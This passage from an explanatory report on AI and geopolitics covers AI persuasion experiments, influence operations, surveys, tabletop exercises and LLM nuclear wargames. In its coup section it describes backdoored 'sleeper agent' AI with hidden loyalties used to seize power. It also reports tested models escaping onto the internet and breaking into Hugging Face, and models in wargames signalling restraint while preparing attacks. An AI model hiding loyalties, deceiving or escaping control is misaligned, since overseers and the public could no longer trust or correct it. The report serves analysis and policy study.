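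| Worked arguments about a basic income into ordinary chats for eight weeks (November 2026) | Another part of the same group | Moved support by 1 percentage point |

The 2025 experiments suggest that a lead in AI need not bring an equal lead in persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Training a small, freely available model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would give a target government falsehoods to expose.

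These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more persuasive. A state that trails in AI could still train a cheaper model for persuasion, as the researchers did.

The petition experiments are more relevant to an uprising, because they measured what people did. AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with it. Someone organising a revolt needs to get people who already agree to act, since an unpopular government may have millions of opponents who stay at home. But signing a petition is quick and safe, while joining a protest against an armed government can be fatal. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and a foreign government would have to get people's attention some other way.

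Secret persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. Velez et al. built an assistant, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then had it argue against their views on a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The change in votes was too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

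The main difficulty was finding an opening to mention a basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, the assistant never mentioned it to 40% of the people in this group. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still about a sixth of the effect of an open conversation.

A government that secretly controlled a popular assistant might therefore gain little from it. If a fifth of a country's voters used the assistant and it moved their votes by one point, the national result would change by 0.2 points, far less than in the average intervention Levin studied. The government could push harder, but users might notice, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began raising claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

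Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on one fairly obscure policy, among Americans who could easily hear other opinions. Controlling a country's news, search engines and AI assistants for many years might have a larger effect. In *AI 2027*, the AI of early 2028 could easily surpass the best intelligence agencies at mass influence campaigns. No experiment has tested such a system, or measured how well AI persuades the army officers and officials who usually decide whether a coup succeeds.

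### Influence operations so far

Real influence campaigns have had less effect than open persuasion has in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found many documented uses of AI to influence people, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than human-written material. Only around 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated.

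People who use AI for propaganda may not be trying to fool anyone. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make or counter propaganda, including in India and Taiwan. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal risks. AI mainly helped propagandists work faster, reach people in other languages and avoid detection.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that secretly joined the American debate about data centres. The network exploited real worries about energy prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Another operation spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little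 or no response.

A third case shows how using AI can expose an operation. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but it refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other secret campaigns. OpenAI learned from those reports about a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

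OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and these may be the clumsier ones. It notes that operators may use several AI models at different stages of their work, so no single company sees everything. A state that led in AI could run a whole operation on its own models and leave no records with a foreign company.

### Seizing the leading state from within

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

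A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only his orders. He might not have to break any law to do this. As commander-in-chief, he could argue that military AI should obey him, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy it before anyone had decided what it should do if he gave illegal orders. Strikes and refusals to obey would be much less effective if AI systems could do the work instead.

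An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or the public while working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Once AI does most AI research, that person could tell one generation of systems to make the next secretly loyal, and so on until a loyal system was running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until a particular moment. So far, this deception is basic and easy to detect. Forethought fears that this will change if the company has much better AI than the people who inspect its products.

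The third danger is exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If progress sped up, those months could create an enormous gap in ability between internal and public models. A company's most senior people might demand unrestricted use for themselves, and AI could replace the researchers who would otherwise have noticed.

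Each danger makes the others worse. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get systems loyal to him into the army, or have it hide loyalties in AI systems where nobody else could find them. A coup might then need very few human supporters, and the leader could replace them once he no longer needed them.

Loyal AI workforces and AI systems with hidden loyalties can bring down a government only after it has put AI in charge of important institutions. Exclusive access to advanced AI could be enough by itself if the AI could take over other people's military systems or help build new forces secretly.

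To rule the world, the plotters would have to seize a state that already had a decisive AI lead or would soon gain one. As an invented example, if the leading state has a 20% chance of gaining such a lead, and a coup there would then have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of both is 2%. Forethought gives no overall probability. A coup might also damage the lead. Engineers could leave or refuse to cooperate, allies could stop supplying parts for chips, and rivals would have a new reason to attack. None of this would do much to stop the plotters if AI had already replaced the engineers and the state no longer needed the allies.

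Other countries could face the same dangers through the AI they import. If a middle power ran its army with AI systems bought from the leading state, hidden loyalties in those systems could let that state, or one of its companies, overthrow the buyer's government. Forethought mentions foreign adversaries as a possible source of hidden loyalties but considers company leaders the greater risk.

Current evidence consists of sleeper agents (models trained to hide a behavior until a trigger appears), the delay between internal use and public release, and the small number of companies at the frontier. The rest of the path to a successful coup is conjecture. It assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and that it will do what the plotters want. If they were wrong about the AI's obedience, it might later remove them too.

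### Could a company overpower its government?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a coup could start in a company. The top American AI companies are within a few months of one another, but *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion could turn that small gap into a vast difference in ability. Other companies' AI might then be useless for defence against the leader's, so the police and the army would have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from it.

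An AI company could gain power by selling its AI to the US government after training it to put the company's interests first. It could also keep its best systems for itself and have them develop weapons that threatened the US armed forces. Both possibilities depend on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing that training. Independent inspectors would check compliance with both rules.

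The first rule would make it hard for a company to keep a secret lead, but it would also spread dangerous abilities. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have restricted its hacking model Mythos to selected organisations while they repaired their software. If foreign customers could also buy the models, rivals could copy them more easily, and the rule would shrink the country's lead as well as the company's. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China would probably limit sales to its own citizens and allies.

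Keeping several companies at similar levels of AI capability would also offer protection, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make AI safe. A reader of her essay objects that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or partly, than to be overpowered by them, as Bostrom also expected. Nationalisation would remove the danger of a company head seizing power but increase the danger of a president doing so, because the president might then decide whom the most capable AI obeyed.

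### Safeguards and whom they protect

The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* fall into three groups, and they work best in combination.

| Safeguard | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI and its users | AI follows the law and refuses to help hide loyalties; no one person commands enough military AI for a coup | The law may be unclear in exactly the crisis that matters |
| Technical checks | Independent audits for hidden loyalties; security that even senior executives cannot bypass | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect |
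| Sharing power | Several suppliers of military AI; access for legislators, courts and outside experts | Wider access can help thieves, terrorists and foreign rivals |

A determined leader could remove many of these protections before seizing power. Forethought replies that a leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. Many would-be dictators may also act only if they find an easy opportunity. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support limits now. This reason will weaken as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

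The most difficult choice is whether to create a single national AI project. It could reduce racing between companies and protect models better against foreign spies. But it would put the best AI in few hands and leave no equally capable developer to check its models for hidden loyalties. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead may well decide that one is necessary.

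Most of these safeguards protect citizens of the leading state from their own rulers and do much less for people elsewhere. One tentative proposal would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens but allow their use abroad. An AI trained to obey the law might refuse to help an American president stage a coup at home but still help him covertly overthrow a foreign government, because American law permits covert action abroad if the president formally approves it and informs Congress.

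Forethought suggests measures that would give foreigners a say, such as letting allied nations oversee any centralised project and giving foreign governments access to AI that is good at strategy. The leading state would have to give up part of its advantage to adopt them.

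## What expert surveys and tabletop exercises found

How a leading state used its advantage, and how its rivals responded, would depend partly on what officials believed and how they behaved under pressure. Researchers survey experts to learn what they believe, and run tabletop exercises to see how people might behave.

### The world of 2035, according to foreign policy experts

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Respondents moved two sliders from 0 to 100. One recorded how many actors they expected to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, from two or three up to dozens. The other recorded how far major countries would follow common, enforceable rules on AI instead of competing national ones. Crossing the two gives four worlds, much as in a scenario matrix. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the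 Next Global Order*, gives them these names:

| | Fragmented rules | Coherent rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Few can build frontier AI** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Many can build frontier AI** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Most respondents were pessimistic about common rules. On a scale where 100 means full coherence, more than 80% gave a score below 50, and the mean was 32. They disagreed much more about capabilities, with 46% expecting a few actors to keep control of frontier AI and 54% expecting it to spread. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60.

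These totals also imply a minimum share for two of the four worlds. If 46% expected concentration and at least 80% expected fragmented rules, at least 26% must have expected both, which is Contested Hegemony. At least 34% must have expected fragmented rules without concentration, which is Fragmented Multipolarity.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, think the split over capabilities probably reflects two incompatible views of AI progress. Some people expect better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford. Others expect new algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap. Some respondents may also have understood "diffusion" differently.

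The survey then asked how seven events, if they happened within three years, would change the answers. More than 60% of respondents thought that capabilities would become more concentrated if a state nationalised a leading AI company or if a serious AI accident occurred. More than 65% thought that capabilities would spread if there were a major open-source release or if a coalition of developing countries trained its own frontier models. For a conflict between the United States and China, 53% thought that it would concentrate capabilities, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their work more closely. The same percentage thought it would fragment the rules.

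More than 70% of the experts surveyed expected a binding treaty to make governance more coherent, which is nearly true by definition. More than 70% also expected this of a serious accident, which is a more informative result. Many of them seem to think governments will agree on rules only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Why an average would mislead

The mean of 32 is a fair summary of the governance answers because most lie in a broad range around it. The capability answers have two peaks, so their mean would describe an outcome few respondents expected. If 46 out of 100 people chose 15 on the slider and 54 chose 85, the mean would be about 53, although nobody chose a number near it. The median would be 85, but it would fall to 15 if five people switched from 85 to 15.

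A government that planned for the average answer might prepare badly for both futures. A middle power has to secure access to frontier AI if only two or three actors can build it, but has to worry more about defending itself against many possible attackers if dozens can. Reporting each group's size and typical answer is therefore better than reporting the average.

The percentage of people who expect an outcome is also different from its probability. Suppose the 46 people who expect concentration are each 60% sure of it, while the other 54 are each 90% sure of diffusion. The average probability they assign to concentration is then 0.46 × 0.6 + 0.54 × 0.1, or 33%. CFR asked people how confident they were, and Brandt and Segal describe the answers as very humble.

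### Who answered, and what the sliders could not record

CFR recruited its respondents from its members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is a poor guide to Chinese expectations. While 73% rated their knowledge of international relations highly, only 39% rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI highly.

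Older respondents were less likely to expect concentration. It was expected by 61% of those aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64, and 32% of those aged 65 or older. The oldest group made up 41% of the people who gave their age. Without it, about 57% would have expected concentration, reversing the majority view. The survey also closed before the faster progress that Amodei has described since the summer of 2026.

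The sliders had no setting for a decisive lead. The "concentrated" end meant two or three actors, which could be two American companies or one American and one Chinese. Someone who expected the United States to dominate China would therefore have given much the same answer as someone who expected a long stalemate between the two countries. A later multiple-choice question distinguished between American dominance, Chinese dominance and two kinds of duopoly.

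In another survey, few experts expected any single state to dominate. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) surveyed geostrategists and forecasters in the autumn of 2025. Only 7% expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China to be. The question covered dominance for any reason, so a respondent could have expected a large American lead in AI but doubted that it would bring dominance.

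### How a tabletop exercise works

The designers of an exercise write a scenario and give each player a role, such as a president's adviser or the head of an AI company. Each turn may represent a few days or several months. At the start of a turn, the players receive a briefing, which can leave out things they would like to know or give one team more information than another. They discuss what to do and announce their decisions, and an umpire works out the consequences using judgement, fixed rules or dice. In a debrief afterwards, the players explain their choices and say what they would change.

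In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" tabletop exercises, ten to sixteen people play the US president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and notetakers record the discussion. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything the scenario does not mention stays as it is today. The exercise has two turns, but RAND writes the second in advance, so the players' advice in the first does not change what happens next.

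According to Rich Girven of RAND, his team had completed 52 runs of nine such scenarios by October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Each published report covers only a few runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers one of the larger sets, ten exercises on AI and biological threats with 119 participants.

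In longer games, the players' decisions can change the course of events. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Four teams play it for four to five hours with cards and dice. In the game run by the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, someone also plays the AI itself. Adler recalls playing this part in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which his AI became more capable.

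| Exercise | Runs | Players | What the designers decided in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 over four years | Four teams | How AI can advance |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | 6 | The US president's advisers | China has decided to race to AGI |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 people as the president's advisers | Uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027* | Governments, companies and the AI | Superintelligence is close, and dice influence the AI's goals |

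### Racing first and cooperating late

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how American advisers might react to a Chinese bid for the lead. In the first turn, players learned that China had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked the government for help.

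Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have traded some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The players had the same briefings, so much of the disagreement came from what they already believed about AGI. A government that believes in a decisive lead could therefore move towards confrontation before anyone has established that such a lead is possible.

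The players saw this gap and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last and what it could be used for. They also wanted a way to check technical claims, since the Chinese timetable might be unrealistic and the American company had a reason to exaggerate.

Races also recurred in games of Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games. It concludes that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. These conclusions rely on what facilitators noticed, and facilitators may remember a dramatic disaster better than an uneventful success. A count of how many games ended in each way would be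 stronger evidence.

Two variants of the AI Futures Project's game suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which state wants to cooperate. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humans stayed in control. In the second, China had these qualities, and AI systems easily took over.

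A player in both games thought China failed because it had little to offer. The United States had far more computing power and did not need a deal as long as it was willing to risk losing control of its AI. By contrast, when the United States proposed a pause in the first game, China's alternative was probably to lose the race, so it would have accepted almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

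If this is right, the leader is best placed to stop a race but has the least reason to try. This fits the commitment problem, but each variant was played only once, by one group of players. The Chinese-led game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to see whether it would do better by pressing for a deal earlier.

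### Sabotage and mistaken blame

In the game with the cautious China, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because its monthly production of new chips was a larger fraction of what remained, and whoever controlled its factories could rebuild much faster than anyone else. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added 3 a month, strikes that destroyed 80 units would raise a month's output from 3% of the world's stock to 15%.

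A strike on data centres meant to stop one country's AI programme could give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. This matters for proposals to deter a decisive lead by threatening such strikes. People could work out this risk without a tabletop exercise, but they may not think to do so until a player orders a strike.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players had to respond to an attack without knowing who was responsible. In the first turn, a cyberattack took control of vehicles, drones and robots, disrupted the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If the attacker was an AI that had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down computer networks. They did not think the government could do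 both.

A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Any government that had already mobilised against China would have found it much harder to ask for help. Smith and colleagues report that the players therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. The players also wanted investigators who could quickly trace an AI attack to its source.

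The scenario has become easier to imagine since July 2026, when, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts, OpenAI revealed that models being tested had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar break-in hit a Chinese military network during a crisis, China's leaders would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

The players' reactions are worth taking seriously because some had held the jobs they were playing. But of the 50 people in the four runs, only 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and only one run consisted entirely of officials. Players with different experience may notice different problems. In May 2026, officials from six federal agencies played another scenario with congressional staff and leaders of AI companies at a RAND retreat at Sunnylands in California (Sunnylands 2026).

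### How much the rules decide

A finding from a tabletop exercise can come from the players' choices or from the rules, and the two are easy to confuse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the potential for rapid change in AI among the insights of the exercise Intelligence Rising. But a game's designers largely determine how fast AI can change in it, so rapid change in the game is not evidence that real AI would advance as fast. The players' responses to that change are more informative, because the designers did not choose them.

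RAND's Two Moonshots exercises had no Chinese team. China's decision to race was scripted, so no player had to justify it or could be persuaded to reverse it. The exercises can therefore help explain how Americans might respond if China raced, but they cannot be used to estimate whether it would. Smith and colleagues also deliberately emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so great.

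The AI Futures Project's games and forecasts have shaped each other. *AI 2027* drew on earlier exercises, and the rounds of Adler's game then followed the forecast's timetable. Any later games that resemble the scenario do so partly because they started from it, so they are not independent evidence for its timetable.

Playing the AI is especially difficult. Adler, who played it, says his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so a game may understate what such a system could do. A game may also overstate the system's abilities. In the game with the cautious China, AI advisers gained great influence by persuading the people who relied on them, but the player who described it was not sure real AI would be so persuasive. In the experiment on secret persuasion by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of conversations with an AI assistant barely changed people's views, though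 that assistant was far less capable than the AI in the game.

Designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. They might tell half the groups in Two Moonshots that a rival could copy AGI within three months, and the other half that it would take five years. If the groups told three months were much less aggressive, that would be good evidence that expectations about diffusion affect how governments race. If both halves were equally aggressive, something else in the scenario or the players would be responsible for the aggression.

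### Language models as heads of state

Getting senior officials together is expensive, so some researchers have AI systems play the states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader tolerated more risk. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

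In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

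No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline. Under a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose, and it won 75% of its games.

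That result resembles the theory of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Payne's closest scenario to a decisive AI lead was a power transition, with a rising state and a declining one. But the 21 games were spread across seven scenarios, an average of three each, so they provide little evidence about any one scenario.

The models are poor stand-ins for governments. Their training text probably included the classic works on nuclear strategy that Payne used to design the game, so if they behave as those works predict, they may be repeating the theory instead of confirming it. A model also decides alone, while a president has advisers, allies and voters, and may be afraid of dying. Repeating the games adds little variety because the same three models played all of them.

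Real leaders have made concessions in a crisis, which these models never did. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China more aggressively than national security experts did. Newer models may behave differently, but then the results would depend on which model a researcher used.

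The results are better evidence about AI advisers, which defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring. A model that never recommends a concession could make a crisis worse. If both governments relied on models with this tendency, each might receive advice to escalate for reasons neither fully understood.

Other exercises mix human and AI players. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the US government in an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. An AI agent that had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played China's government. In a crisis over Taiwan, the agent first focused on West Coast ports, delaying traffic for three to five days, and later attacked the software that schedules cargo.

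CSIS concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively. But there has been no such war to compare its choices with, and an agent that learns from past operations may miss a new strategy. The rules also helped the attacker. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets and needed three more tokens than its opponent on a target to win it. The agent responded after the Americans had set up their defences. If both sides have 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each target, the attacker can put six on each of five targets and win all five.

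The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether an AI adversary is believable. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries faced one in an imaginary Arctic crisis. Experienced officials can notice moves that no government would make, but they can also find an opponent realistic when it chooses differently from the state it represents. According to *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming* (2025), the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, use their system Snow Globe to study how people and AI can work together. People play alongside or against its AI characters.

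### Beliefs, moves and frequencies

A survey can put the same question to hundreds of people, so it is much better than an exercise for measuring how widely experts hold a belief. But an expert can call a war unlikely without having thought through what a frightened government would do. In an exercise, players have to make choices and respond to each other's. They can discover that striking data centres would raise the value of Taiwan, or that blaming China for an attack might rule out the help they needed.

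Neither surveys nor exercises can be used to estimate how often such things would happen in reality. Survey percentages depend on whom the organisers invite, as the age groups in CFR's sample demonstrate. The first problem with exercises is that they are run only a few times. Even if half of all possible runs of a scenario would end in cooperation, a set of four runs would include no cooperation about 6% of the time.

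More runs would reduce this problem, but they would not correct a misleading rule. Suppose real governments have a 40% chance of cooperating in time, but a game starts too late and gives them only 10%. Running it a thousand times would produce a precise estimate close to 10%, not 40%. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as preparedness, not prediction, and its reports mostly list information, abilities and plans that players wished they had.

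Surveys and tabletop exercises could be more useful together. Before an exercise, researchers could ask each player how likely a decisive lead was, how long a follower would take to catch up, and whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. They could then compare the answers with what the players did. Two Moonshots suggests that those who expect a lasting advantage will act more aggressively, and researchers could measure how much more by running a larger series of exercises and recording players' beliefs.
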